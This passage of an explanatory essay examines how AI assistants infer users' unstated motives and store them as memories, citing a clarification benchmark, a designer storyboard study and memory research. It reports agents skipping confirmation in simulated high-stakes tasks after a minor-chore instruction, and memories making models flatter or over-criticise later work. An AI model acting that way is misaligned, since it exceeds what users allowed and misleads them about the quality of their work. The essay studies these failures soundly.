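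The average score was 12.8%, and 12 of the 20 models scored below 10%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, far above the rest, but its score fell with almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Deployed assistants nearly always have such instructions.

In another part of the benchmark, simulated users had strange values, such as caring about palindromic numbers, and faced a choice between that value and a conventional benefit such as money. Sturgeon and colleagues scored models on whether they went along with the user rather than steering them towards the conventional benefit. The average score was 41.6%. Meta's models scored 56.2%, and Anthropic's, which did best on the benchmark as a whole, came last at 23.3%. A wish to be seen at the top table is less eccentric than a love of palindromes, but people disapprove of it more.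 A model that steers users towards conventional benefits might try to talk Mara into a seat with a better view.

The scores predate both current guidance documents and are for models that developers have since replaced. One language model wrote the requests and another graded the replies. To check the grading, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. The grading model agreed moderately with their average judgement, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but individual people agreed less with the average of the others, at 0.32.

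A low score on the benchmark isn't always a fault. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and prefer a good guess to a delay. The missing information was also the kind that people give freely when asked, so the benchmark didn't test whether models can think of an indirect question, such as asking about tables when a user wouldn't admit to a grudge.

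### What product designers chose

Designers given the same problem preferred caution. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held 13 two-hour sessions with 26 people who build AI products in the United States, each pairing an engineer with a designer or user researcher. Each pair chose one of six stories in which an AI system misreads somebody, then drew a storyboard of a system that could infer mental states and handle the situation better. In one story, three friends are planning a holiday. Two like the proposed itinerary and the third, Lily, says nothing, and the assistant books everything.

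Most pairs had their systems make a suggestion or ask for confirmation before acting, because they expected some inferences to be wrong. Three of the pairs working on Lily's trip had the assistant propose new dates or other plans. One pair turned a kitchen robot, which had barged in on a couple cooking together, into a tablet that could chime to offer help. Another pair gave a family assistant a timer so that it would wait for an angry mother to calm down before asking her anything. That pair noticed that she could be both upset about her broken china and angry with herself, which a system designed to find a single true motive would miss.

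The same people were much less restrained about collecting data. To work out why Lily was quiet, they considered facial expressions, health records, photo albums and private messages. Several raised privacy concerns, and one engineer asked about such systems, "do the people want to be seen?" The researchers had told them to ignore practical constraints while designing, which partly explains why they wanted so much data. No users tried the designs, so the study is evidence only of what practitioners consider sensible.

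One pair found a problem that Mara's assistant would also face. Their system inferred from medical information that Lily was in pain and suggested a gentler trip. Explaining the real reason would expose her condition to her friends, but giving another reason would be lying about how it had decided. The researcher in the pair concluded that the AI "would have to lie in a way in order to be transparent".

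The dilemma is narrower than she feared. The assistant can truthfully say that the new itinerary has less walking and costs the same, which gives the friends what they need to choose. It would be lying only if it claimed this was its whole reason. If someone asks directly whether Lily is unwell, it can decline to discuss her, though refusing may reveal something unless it refuses such questions about everyone.

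### User models that people can view and correct

The risk in Lily's case was telling her friends, while a user model raises the question of what to show the user. If Mara can read what the assistant has stored about her, she can correct its mistakes and limit what it uses, which weakens many of the objections to silent inference.

Mara would have good reason to look, because a mistaken entry about her would go with her to the next company's assistant. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) discusses a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving stored memories from other assistants into Gemini. Google's demonstration shows a block of text summarising one person's memories, which the user can add with a click. In Gaertner's view, such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

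Correct entries can also cause errors when a model applies them too widely. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six leading models with and without memories from earlier, harmless sessions. When users had asked an agent to stop seeking confirmation during minor coding chores, it also skipped confirmation in simulated high-stakes tasks. Memories of users seeking emotional support made models too kind about later mathematical work, arguments and poems, while memories of users saying that uncritical feedback had harmed them made models too harsh. The errors arose both when models recorded a memory and when they acted on it.

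So Mara needs to be able to limit where an entry applies, as well as correct it. "Seat me apart from him" might be right for the dinner, but it could do harm in the spring if the assistant took it as a reason to mark down his part of a joint project in a performance review. An entry could include limits, such as the event it applies to and the date the assistant should delete it.

Letting users correct the assistant's record works well for unstated motives. If the assistant has recorded that a man likes quiet restaurants because he dislikes crowds, he can change the reason to his father's poor hearing. One difficulty with motives users could not admit is that they will often delete true and false entries alike. Mara would delete "resents her colleague" whether or not it was true. The assistant should therefore obey her deletion as an instruction, and the company shouldn't treat it as evidence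 for or against the grudge or use it to train the system to guess better.

Displaying the motive also exposes it. Mara may open the page while sharing her screen, or her employer may have access to the account. Even alone, she might dislike reading the entry in a company's words, as some people did when they looked at ChatGPT's inferences about them. Hiding the entry would spare her this, but the company would still hold something about her that she couldn't challenge.

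A company could store the arrangement without the motive. "Prefers a seat near the stage at company events" is useful next year, and Mara can confirm or delete it without admitting anything. But an entry without its reason is easier to misapply. If she wanted that seat only because the chief executive was there, the assistant will put her near the stage even when he is at the back. That mistake would matter little. Omitting the motive does less to hide the grudge, because anyone who reads a standing note to keep two people apart will wonder why.

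It is safer to keep no record of motives like the grudge. If an entry would be too embarrassing to show the user, the assistant shouldn't store it. The assistant could still use the suspicion to choose a neutral question during the task, then discard it. This loses some continuity, and the assistant could still reach the same conclusion next month because the emails are still there.

To prevent that, Mara would have to restrict what the assistant may infer or which sources it may use. A narrow restriction, such as "draw no conclusions about me and him", would suggest to anyone who saw it that there was something to conclude. A broad one, covering everybody she works with, would not reveal this, and the company could make it the default for all users. But Mara would then have to tell the assistant herself that two of the directors aren't on speaking terms.
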